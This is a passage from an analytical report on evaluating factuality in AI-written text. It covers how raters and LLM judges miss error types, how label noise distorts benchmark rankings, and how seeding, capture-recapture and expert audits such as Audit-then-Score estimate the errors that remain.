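The shared correction greatly enlarged an existing error. Fiedler explains this with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (S − f in the notation above). J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. A shared correction divides the measured gap between two models by J, so the weaker the judge, the more the correction magnifies its bias. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Separate calibrations removed the false confidence but left intervals too wide to be useful.

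The biology result shows that a judge's error rates can differ a lot between the systems it compares. It doesn't show that error types are the cause, since Fiedler did not sort the wrong answers by type. His mathematics questions are perhaps more worrying, because the judges' J was equal for the two models within the margin of error. The models were practically tied, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead of 6 to 9 points, more than the raw scores did.

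Lee and colleagues got better results on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Their correction brought an LLM judge's estimates closer to the users' votes for all six models they tested. They drew the calibration examples at random from the same pool as the test examples, so the mix of easy and hard examples was about the same in both.

A correction can also do nothing at all. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an LLM judge with a recall of about 0.2 checked conversations with transaction agents. In one batch it flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Zero divided by 0.2 is still zero. If the judge had really had a 20% chance of catching each defect independently, it would have missed all 23 only about 0.6% of the time, so its sensitivity in that batch was probably lower. (The comparison is loose, because the 0.2 refers to patterns of defects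 and not to single turns of a conversation, and similar defects tend to go unnoticed together.)

### The better metric with the lower score

Missed errors also distort the scores of automatic metrics. Suppose a gold standard has 1,000 claims (the numbers are again invented). Two metrics, P and Q, mark each claim as correct or as an error, and neither ever marks a correct claim as an error. Within each type of error, whether a metric misses an error is independent of whether the raters miss it.

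| | Claims | Marked in the gold labels | Marked by P | Marked by Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Hard errors | 100 | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| Correct claims | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both metrics agree with the gold labels on all 800 correct claims. Each metric also agrees with the raters on 68 of the easy errors, marking the same 64 and missing the same 4.

P agrees with the raters on 74 of the hard errors (both mark 2 and both miss 72), while Q agrees with them on only 32 (both mark 16 and both miss 16). This accounts for the whole difference in total agreements, which are 942 for P and 900 for Q.

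| Metric | Score against the gold labels | Score against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| P | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Q | 90.0% | 96.0% |
| A metric that marks nothing | 90.0% | 80.0% |

Q catches 160 of the 200 errors but scores no better than a program that calls every claim correct. Most of P's advantage comes from the 72 hard errors that both P and the raters missed, because each one counts as a right answer for P.

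The same thing happens with any type of error that raters usually miss. If raters catch a share s of a type and the metric catches a share m, and their misses are independent, then

agreement on that type = s × m + (1 − s) × (1 − m) = 1 − s + m × (2s − 1)

When s is below one half, the last bracket is negative, so every improvement in m lowers the metric's score. Tuning a metric on such labels would train it to miss hard errors.

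Other common scores don't all fail in the same way. Measured against the gold labels, Q's precision is 50%, because 80 of the 160 claims it marks are labeled "correct". P's precision is 73%. F1 also puts P first, at 69% against 62%. But recall puts Q first, at 80% against 66%, because recall is calculated only from the errors that the raters marked. A metric with high recall and many apparent false alarms may therefore be bad, or it may be flagging errors that the raters missed, and someone has to read the apparent false alarms to find out which.

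The Rogan-Gladen correction can't fix Q's estimate of the error rate, because a developer would normally calibrate the correction against the same gold labels. Q marks 16% of the claims as errors. Measured against these labels, it catches 80% of errors and wrongly marks 80 of 900 correct claims, or 8.9%. The correction then gives (16 − 8.9) ÷ (80 − 8.9), which is 10%. This is the same rate the raters measured, because the correction assumes their labels are correct. The true error rate is 20%, so Q's uncorrected figure was closer.

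### When metrics and raters miss the same errors

So far the metrics' misses have been independent of the raters'. Suppose instead that they overlap as much as possible, so that P's 10 misses are all among the raters' 20, and Q's 80 misses include all of those 20. P now scores 99.0% against the gold labels and Q scores 94.0%, although their true accuracy has not changed.

The overlap makes both metrics look better than they are and widens the false gap between them from 4.2 points to 5. P gets a nearly perfect score even though it misses 110 of the 200 errors. Anyone who sees a metric agree with people 99% of the time is likely to conclude that it could replace them. It would reproduce most of their judgments, but it would also miss almost every error they miss.

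The opposite case is just as misleading. If the raters had missed all 80 of Q's hard errors, and the easy errors stayed as they were at first, Q's score would fall to 86.8%. Q would then rank last even though it would be the ideal assistant for these raters.

In practice, raters and metrics probably miss some of the same errors. A metric trained on human labels will tend to miss the errors that the raters missed, and if raters and metric use the same search results, a missing page affects both. Assisted verification can also cause overlap. Jain and colleagues found that raters who see a model's verdict tend to follow it when it is wrong, so a metric built on the same model is scored as correct when it repeats mistakes that the model introduced into the labels.

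### Error types in basketball reports

Thomson and Reiter's gold standard for computer-written basketball reports records the type of each error, including "context" and "not checkable", so it can show things that most gold standards can't. However, the work is old, and the systems that wrote the reports are far behind current ones.

The table gives some direct evidence that human raters miss some types of error more often than others. It covers errors that at least two of the three raters marked, and shows how often the remaining rater marked nothing.

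| Error type | Errors | Remaining rater marked nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | 105 | 20% |
| Wrong number | 184 | 23% |
| Other wrong word | 80 | 34% |
| Context error | 19 | 47% |

The real differences may be larger, since the table excludes errors that fewer than two raters noticed. But 19 context errors are too few for a precise figure.

*Generation Challenges* (Thomson and Reiter, 2021), a report on a later competition for error-finding methods, illustrates a context error with a text pieced together from several systems' output. The text gives a Memphis Grizzlies player's points, followed by the statement that Isaiah Thomas "added 15 points". Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. The "not checkable" label partly reflects a rule that raters could look at no more than four earlier games, so they could not check a player's season average.

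The three systems that wrote the reports also made different mixes of errors. These are average numbers of errors per report, from 20 reports by each system:

| System | Wrong names and numbers | Context errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 16.3 | 0.3 | 24.3 |
| From 2019 | 13.2 | 0.6 | 19.3 |
| From 2020 | 10.2 | 1.7 | 17.5 |

Both conditions that can reverse a ranking are therefore present in real data, but here the newest system still has the fewest errors under both counts. Counting only names and numbers gives it 23% fewer errors than the 2019 system, while the full count gives it only 9% fewer. Even the full count probably favours the newest system slightly, because that system made the most context errors, which raters often overlook.

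Four teams entered the 2021 competition and tested their methods on 30 further reports with 622 errors in the gold standard. One entry, from Laval University, used a form of assisted verification in which software highlighted possible errors and one person then marked the report. The table gives the share of gold-standard errors that each method found.

| Error type | Person with highlighting | Best automatic method | Other three automatic methods |
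|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | 92% | 75% | 0–59% |
| Wrong number | 86% | 78% | 21–70% |
| Other wrong word | 68% | 51% | 1–36% |
| Context error | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Not checkable | 24% | 0% | 0–50% |
| All errors | 84% | 69% | 8–52% |

None of the automatic methods found any context errors. The best one, from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University, checks each sentence separately, so it can't detect that Thomas is in the wrong team's paragraph. These misses barely lower its overall score, because only about 4% of the errors in the 60 training reports were context errors. If the raters had used a list of labels without "context", nobody would have known about this gap, and the method's recall would have been slightly higher.

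The person with highlighting marked only 24% of the claims that were not checkable. The software alone highlighted half of them, among many false alarms, so the person must have rejected at least half of its correct hints. The person found 75% of the context errors in the gold standard, but 60% of the context errors that the person marked were not in it. Some of these were surely false alarms. Others may have been real errors that the majority of the original raters missed, just as Q's best catches count against it in the invented example.

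The automatic methods also tended to miss the same errors. All four missed the same 84 of the 622 errors, whereas their overall recall would predict about 42 shared misses if they missed errors independently. Part of the overlap comes from error types that are generally hard to detect. Wrong words, context errors and uncheckable claims made up 45% of the shared misses but only 30% of all errors. Thomson and Reiter warned that this weakness could grow as systems learned to avoid simple errors.

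### Mislabelled claims in fact-checking benchmarks

Labels can also be wrong without favouring any type of error. Suppose that labels are wrong at random, with the same probability ε for every claim. A metric with true accuracy a then has a measured accuracy of

ε + a × (1 − 2ε)

If ε is 6.7%, metrics with true accuracies of 96% and 89% would score about 90% and 84%. Random noise lowers both scores and narrows the gap between them. On average it doesn't change their order, but it can swap metrics whose scores are close.

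*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) checked 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks for wrong labels. Each example pairs a statement with a document, and the label records whether the document supports the statement. Four language models judged every example, and people reviewed those where at least one model disagreed with the label and gave reasons that three automatic judges accepted. The reviewers found 117 of these 344 examples mislabelled and 159 ambiguous. In the other 68, the model was wrong.

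Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of nine automatic checkers. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second place to fifth. It went from 0.7 points ahead of OpenAI's o1 to 4.2 points behind.

These results concern label noise and ambiguity. Seo and colleagues sort the ambiguous examples by cause, such as an incomplete document or a word with two meanings, but they don't say which types of factual error the original labels had missed. Most of the wrong labels were false alarms rather than missed errors. The counts before and after the clean-up imply that at least about 70 of the 117 corrections changed "not supported" to "supported".

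There is also a reason to doubt the new ranking. People reviewed a label only if one of the four models had disagreed with it, so the clean-up could move labels towards the models' verdicts and never away from them. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the comparison, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and may well share their habits. An error that the original raters and all four models missed would have stayed in the benchmark as a correct claim. (They also warn that their total of 16% wrong or ambiguous labels doesn't apply to the full benchmarks, because they had filtered and rebalanced the examples first.)

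Huang and colleagues object more generally to scoring checkers against fixed labels, because unaided specialists got so many of their test claims wrong.

### GPT-5's grader and its human checkers

For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used a language model with web access to extract claims from answers to typical ChatGPT prompts and look for errors. To test this grader, people independently judged the same claims, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did.

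If the human labels had been the gold standard, the grader's accuracy would have been 75%, and the errors that only it caught would have counted as its mistakes. This is evidence that human raters miss errors that a model can find. OpenAI doesn't break the disagreements down by error type, so they aren't evidence that raters miss some types more than others. The inspection covered only the claims on which the raters and the grader disagreed, so it couldn't reveal errors that both had missed.

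The 75% is also hard to square with the error rates that the grader reported. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the same document, has these figures:

| Model | Incorrect claims |
|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% |

If the grader marks at most 13% of claims as errors and people disagree with it on 25%, then at least 12% of all the claims must be ones that people marked as errors and the grader accepted. That doesn't fit well with a grader that finds more errors than people do. The most likely explanation is that the claims people judged included far more errors than usual, but OpenAI doesn't say how it chose them.

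If the grader raises no false alarms, the rule for systems A and B shows how secure this ranking is. gpt-5-thinking would actually be worse than o3 only if the grader's sensitivity to gpt-5-thinking's errors were less than 35% of its sensitivity to o3's (4.5 ÷ 12.7). That is a bigger difference than the one between A and B, so gpt-5-thinking probably does rank ahead of o3, although the size of the improvement is less certain. gpt-5-main's lead over o3 is less secure, because a ratio below 76% would reverse it, and the ratio for A and B was 57%. Almost any difference in the kinds of errors o3 and GPT-4o make could change their order.

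## Estimating and reducing the errors that remain

A developer can't count the errors that raters missed, but can estimate their number in two established ways. In seeding, the developer plants known errors and measures what share of them the raters find. In capture-recapture, the developer compares the errors that two raters find independently. Both methods can give badly wrong estimates when some errors are much harder to find than others.

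### Scaling up from planted errors

Harlan Mills proposed seeding for computer programs in 1972. If testers find 30 of 40 planted errors, they have found 75% of them. As Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, explains, this figure also estimates the share of real errors found, provided that the planted errors are representative of the real ones. The estimate is then

estimated real errors = real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found

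If the same testers found 45 real errors, the estimated total is 45 ÷ 0.75 = 60, so about 15 remain. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, raters with critiques found 45% of the planted flaws, so the formula would imply more than one missed flaw for every flaw found.

To see how the method can fail, take the 100 easy and 100 hard errors from the previous section's invented gold standard. A rater who catches 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones finds 80 + 20 = 100 real errors. The estimate depends on which 50 errors the developer planted:

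| Planted errors | Planted errors found | Estimated real errors | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 40 (80%) | 125 | 200 |
| 25 easy, 25 hard | 25 (50%) | 200 | 200 |
| 50 hard | 10 (20%) | 500 | 200 |

The estimate is right only if the mix of invented errors matches the mix of real ones, which the developer doesn't know. Easy errors are also the easiest to invent, so a careless developer will probably get a figure like the one in the first row.

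A developer can avoid this problem by estimating each type separately. The rater's 80 easy finds divided by 0.8 give an estimate of 100 easy errors, and the 20 hard finds divided by 0.2 give an estimate of 100 hard errors, whatever mix the developer planted. But the estimate for hard errors is rough. With 50 hard errors planted, chance alone could easily move the measured sensitivity from 20% to between 9% and 31%, which would put the estimate between about 65 and 225.

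Software engineers have long disagreed about whether planted errors resemble real ones. One textbook from the 1980s argued that planted errors are much easier to find, but *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* found the two roughly comparable, with both varying widely in difficulty. The researchers took 17 programs that different people had written for the same task, made 408 versions with one planted error each, and measured how long each version ran before it failed. Errors of the same type were not equally hard to find, so sorting errors by type only partly accounts for differences in difficulty. Planted errors also occasionally corrected natural ones.

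When planting errors in AI-written text, the developer has to match the kinds of error that survive verification. For omissions, the developer deletes a vital point from an answer. If raters find none of the deletions, the formula gives no estimate because it would divide by zero, but the developer has learned that the raters miss omissions.

### Comparing what two raters find

Capture-recapture comes from biology. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate how many fish migrated into the Limfjord in Denmark, and to Lincoln's estimate of waterfowl in 1930. A biologist catches some animals, marks them, releases them and later makes a second catch. If a quarter of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the population. With two raters, the errors that one rater finds are the marked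 animals, and the other rater's finds are the second catch:

estimated total = errors rater 1 found × errors rater 2 found ÷ errors both found

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the formula from a table with four cells. Let a be the number of errors both raters found, b the number only rater 1 found, c the number only rater 2 found, and d the unknown number both missed. If the raters' finds are independent, rater 2 catches the same share of the errors that rater 1 found as of those that rater 1 missed:

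a ÷ (a + b) = c ÷ (c + d), so d = b × c ÷ a

Adding a, b, c and d gives the formula above. The next table applies it to the same 200 errors, with two such raters.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found by each rater | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Found by both | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| Found by at least one | 96 | 36 | 132 |
| Missed by both | 4 | 64 | 68 |
| **Estimated total** | **100** | **100** | **147** |

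If the types of error are pooled, the estimated total is 100 × 100 ÷ 68 = 147. The raters found 132 errors together, which implies that 15 remain, but the true number remaining is 68. The estimate is too low because four-fifths of the errors rater 1 found are easy ones. Rater 2 catches 68% of the errors rater 1 found but only 50% of all errors, and the formula uses 68% as rater 2's detection rate for all errors.

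Estimating each type separately works here too, but the estimate for hard errors depends on only four errors that both raters found. If they had happened to share two, the estimate would be 200, and with eight it would be 50. If they shared none, the formula would divide by zero. The statistician Douglas Chapman's version avoids this by adding 1 to each of the three counts and subtracting 1 from the result. Webster and Kemp warn that such widely used estimates are often too small.

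Other failures are harder to fix by counting each type of error separately. Raters who see the same search results or the same critique tend to find the same errors. If both found the same 100, the estimate would be 100 and the developer would conclude that none remained. Errors that neither rater can find don't affect the estimate. For example, adding 50 false claims about private documents to the text would leave an estimate of 147 unchanged.

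False alarms raise the estimate. If each rater also marked 20 correct claims, with none in common, the formula would give 120 × 120 ÷ 68 = 212, which is close to the true 200 only by accident. *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016), which uses a related method from ecology for data sets checked by crowd workers, assumes for simplicity that workers never mark a clean record as an error. A developer who uses either method on AI-written text would first have to check that the marked errors are real.

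### Tests on documents with known errors

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested capture-recapture on real inspections. Software professionals at NASA had read eight requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. The researchers compared the estimated number of defects with the true number for every possible group of two to six readers of each document.

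Most estimates were too low. With fewer than four readers, no method met the researchers' standard for accuracy, which required a typical error within 20% and no wild overestimates. They recommend the jackknife, a method that allows some defects to be harder to find than others, but with three readers its estimates were still typically 27% too low. Three is also the most common number of raters in the papers that Mei and colleagues surveyed, so a typical gold standard has too few raters for a reliable estimate.

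Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, tried to correct the underestimate by grouping errors. As Briand and colleagues describe the experiment, people looked for spelling and grammar mistakes in a text, and the estimate without grouping was too low. Separating the mistakes found by more than 40% of readers from the rest brought the estimate closer, but it was still too low. Grouping the mistakes found by only one reader separately made it too high. Grouping errors by how many people found them therefore helps, but the estimate depends on the cutoff.

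A developer may only need to know whether to continue checking, and a less precise estimate can be enough for that. El-Emam and Laitenberger give the example of a document with 30 defects, of which inspectors find 20. An estimate of 24 total defects is wrong by 20%, but if the organization requires inspectors to find at least 57% of defects, the document passes whether the total is 24 or 30. In their simulations of two inspectors with different mixes of easy and hard defects, Chapman's version led to the best decisions.

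That tolerance is limited. In the invented example with 200 errors, the two raters found 66% of them, but based on the estimate of 147 total errors, they appear to have found 90%. A developer who required them to find 80% would stop checking too early.

### Planted errors in research reports

Huang and colleagues used planted errors to test the specialists who labelled their benchmark of AI-written research reports. They recruited PhD students who had published and reviewed papers in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health or engineering management. They chose students because more senior researchers in a pilot had often paid less attention to fine details.

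Each expert wrote six research questions in their own specialty. AI research systems wrote reports to answer them, and the expert chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The experts knew that the material contained hidden tests and that full pay, which averaged about 30 dollars an hour, depended on passing them. These conditions should have favoured careful work. But the test set has 15 reports, which at three per expert implies only five experts, so the results may not apply to specialists in general.

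The hidden tests contained three classes of planted error. A collection error is a fault in the sources, such as an invented reference or a finding credited to the wrong paper. An analysis error misreads or wrongly combines evidence. A generalization error claims more than the evidence supports. The researchers give one example of each:

| Class | Original sentence | Planted version |
|---|---|---|
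| Collection | Credits two findings about antibiotic resistance to two different papers | Swaps the papers |
| Analysis | About one bacterial cell in 1,000 carries a resistance gene | One in 300 |
| Generalization | Perseverance was among the factors associated with better listening scores | It was the primary factor, and age and motivation had little influence |

The full list of more than 20 error types that guided this work includes omitting counter-evidence and "base-rate neglect", which means reporting a large relative gain on a tiny baseline. The misleading claim that the drug "cuts relapse by a third" is close to base-rate neglect. The paper doesn't report the experts' results for any class or type of error, so readers can't tell which errors the experts tended to miss.

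Working alone, the experts judged 87 of the 143 hidden test claims correctly (60.8%). Their score mostly reflects how many errors they missed, because 120 of the claims were planted errors and only 23 were correct. Answering "unsupported" every time would have scored about 84%. The experts caught at least 64 of the 120 errors (if they accepted all 23 correct claims) and at most 87 (if they accepted none), so their sensitivity was between 53% and 73%.

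The experts did not learn which claims were tests until about a month after the last round of checking. The researchers then explained how they had made the test claims, and the experts agreed with 99.3% of the intended labels. This suggests they could recognize nearly all the errors once someone pointed them out. It is weaker evidence that the labels were right, because people who have just read an explanation of an error are likely to accept it.

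### Auditing the agents' verdicts

The experts then used the procedure described earlier, in which a software agent disputes labels and an expert judges its reasons. Huang and colleagues call it Audit-then-Score because they score the agent only after the labels are updated, against the new labels. The researchers ran three rounds with progressively better agents. They did not tell the experts how good each agent was, but did tell them that the agents' verdicts and the experts' own could be wrong.

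| Round | Agent | Accuracy on hidden tests | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

By the same calculation as before, the final accuracy means that the labels caught at least 89% of the planted errors. The three rounds together took about half as much expert time as the initial labelling.

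The paper also breaks down how experts responded to an agent. The breakdown appears to cover round one, though the paper doesn't specify this, because the cases that end with a correct label add up to the accuracy after that round.

| Expert at first | Agent | Expert after the audit | Share of test claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
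| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

The agent was right on about 73% of the claims, and the experts who audited it did better than either the agent or experts working alone. When an expert was right and the agent was wrong, the expert accepted the agent's verdict about one time in six. Jain and colleagues' raters did much worse when they saw a wrong verdict, but the tasks and people differed too much for a direct comparison.

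More than half of the wrong labels that remained after round one were on claims that the expert and the agent had both judged wrongly. No expert corrected any of these, partly because the procedure reopens a claim only if the agent disagrees with the label, and a shared mistake usually causes no disagreement. Stronger agents can expose some shared mistakes later. The number of wrong test labels fell from 28 after round one to 13 after round three.

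The study had no control group of experts who checked the disputed claims again without an agent, so some of the improvement could come from taking a second look. A second look is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, since accuracy kept rising as the agents improved.

Developers could reduce their work by auditing fewer disagreements. In a replay of the data, auditing a random three-quarters of the disagreements in each round gave a final accuracy of 89.5%, nearly as high as auditing all of them, while auditing a quarter gave 76.2%. The researchers also tried accepting a change only if a second software agent agreed with the expert. This raised accuracy slightly in round two but lowered it slightly in round three, because the rule blocked some good corrections as well as bad ones.

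The updated labels are a less neutral test of the agents that helped produce them. DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4% on the finished benchmark, compared with 69.1% for the best competing system. But DeepFact-Eval had challenged the labels in two rounds and most of its competitors had not, so some of its lead may come from labels that were changed to agree with its judgments. Huang and colleagues recognize this risk and plan to have experts check the benchmark again whenever updates change more than 5% of its labels.

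### Second looks at older benchmarks

Huang and colleagues also ran DeepFact-Eval on three existing benchmarks and examined claims on which it disagreed with the human labels.

SciFact contains scientific claims, their labels, and the sentences from research abstracts that are supposed to justify those labels. DeepFact-Eval's verdict differed from the label in 29 of 188 cases. In 12 of those 29, the sentences did not justify the label. One claim was that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. An annotator labeled it "supported" based on a true finding that covered only common variants of the gene, but a rare variant does raise the risk.

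Experts then compared the reasons for both verdicts in the other 17 cases, without knowing which came from the agent. They favoured the benchmark in 6, favoured the agent in 4 and couldn't decide 7. The researchers assumed the agent was right in 40% of all 17 cases, its share of the 10 decided ones, and counted the 12 unjustified labels in its favour. This raised its estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. That estimate is generous, because a label can be right even if the sentences provided don't prove it. If all 12 labels were right, the same calculation would give about 88%.

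Factcheck-Bench contains claims from language models' answers to general questions. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 36 of 200 labels, and the researchers judged that 32 of these disagreements probably came from problems with the labels. For example, one statement labeled false was that an abacus doesn't need large amounts of energy. According to the paper's main text, DeepFact-Eval's accuracy rises from 82% to 93% after the audit, but reversing 32 labels would raise it to 98%. The researchers did the audit themselves, so outside experts might have reversed fewer labels.

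DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 90 of 200 labels in the third benchmark, ExpertQA. Experts rechecked 30 of the disputed claims without seeing either verdict and agreed with the agent on 28. Neither ExpertQA nor Factcheck-Bench includes the reasons for each label, so the researchers could rarely tell whether the original annotator had made a mistake or understood the claim differently. All three audits, like Seo and colleagues' clean-up, covered only disagreements, so they could not reveal shared errors.

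### Remedies for each kind of error

Showing raters evidence without a verdict limits over-reliance on the assistant, but it doesn't give them a missing unit, source or label. Filling those gaps requires changing the task.

| Error | Change to the task | Evidence from human raters | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference error | Separate reading of the whole answer | Indirect | One more reading per answer |
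| Omission | List of key points written before reading | Lists find many omissions, but the comparison with edited lists is indirect | About two and a half hours per question |
| Misleading true statement | Question about what a reader would conclude | Indirect | One more judgment per statement, or a small survey |
| Uncheckable claim | "Unresolved" label | Raters can use it but often disagree about it | Little time, more disagreement |
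| Any error that someone later disputes | Published reasons for each label | Audits with experts | Writing the reasons and settling disputes |

None of the studies described here measures how many more errors raters catch with any of the first four changes than without it. The case for these changes comes from experiments on related tasks.

A separate reading lets the rater judge the links between claims that a list leaves out, though the best evidence for it comes from automatic checkers in the MontageLie test. A quick reading for general quality would probably achieve little. Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues warn in *DREAM* that fluent writing and matching citations can hide factual and reasoning errors from automatic evaluators, and they may hide them from people too. The rater could instead write down each conclusion and the facts it depends on.

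Reading a whole 400-word answer might take a few minutes, but a research report with hundreds of claims would take far longer. Huang and colleagues found in their pilot that annotators' attention declined over long sessions, so it would make sense for raters to read the whole answer in a separate session, before they are tired from checking individual claims.

A rater can compare the answer with a list of key points. Writing the list before reading the answer, and without a model's draft, reduces the risk that the list and the answer omit the same facts. TREC's assessors spent about two and a half hours per question on this, but developers can reuse a list for every system that answers the question. With 20 systems, the list takes 7.5 minutes per answer, plus the time to match each answer to it. The time is much harder to justify for a single answer to a question that nobody will ask again.

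To catch misleading true statements, the form could include the question "What would a reader conclude from this, and is that conclusion true?" Rogers and colleagues' participants could usually identify misleading true statements when they knew the facts, which suggests that raters could answer the question if they found the missing context. Asking every rater about every sentence would be slow and might produce many false alarms, so a developer could limit the question to comparisons, percentages and claims about causes. If raters disagree about what readers would conclude, the developer could give 50 readers a one-minute survey, which would take less than an hour of their time in total.

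With an "unresolved" label, raters don't have to guess. Huang and colleagues describe a report that calls reinforcement learning "the most promising approach" to scheduling projects under changing conditions. The expert checking the claim found recent reviews that described the approach as promising, but no systematic comparison that ranked it above the alternatives, and so marked the claim "inconclusive". If the only options had been "supported" and "contradicted", the expert could not have recorded that distinction.

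The label takes almost no effort to add, but it can lead to more disagreement, as it did for Thorne and colleagues and in *MUCH*. It also has little effect if developers merge it with another label before calculating the scores. Publishing the number of unresolved claims separately would let readers see how much the result depends on them.

Published reasons help with any type of error, but only after someone questions a label. In the SciFact audit, for example, the researchers could point to the exact sentence that failed to support a label. Huang and colleagues don't say how much time the written reasons added, but their benchmark took at least 25 minutes per claim in total, which is more than many projects can spare. A short quotation with a sentence of explanation would be a less time-consuming minimum.

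An error that looks correct to everyone may go unquestioned even when reasons are published. A developer could look for such errors by having someone new check a random sample of undisputed labels, with much more time and no access to the old verdicts. If 5% of undisputed labels were wrong, a sample of 80 would contain about four mistakes. *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* cautions against scaling up from a small sample like this, because errors are fairly rare and checking the sample perfectly is difficult and expensive. But the four mistakes could reveal a type of error that the developer had not thought to plant.
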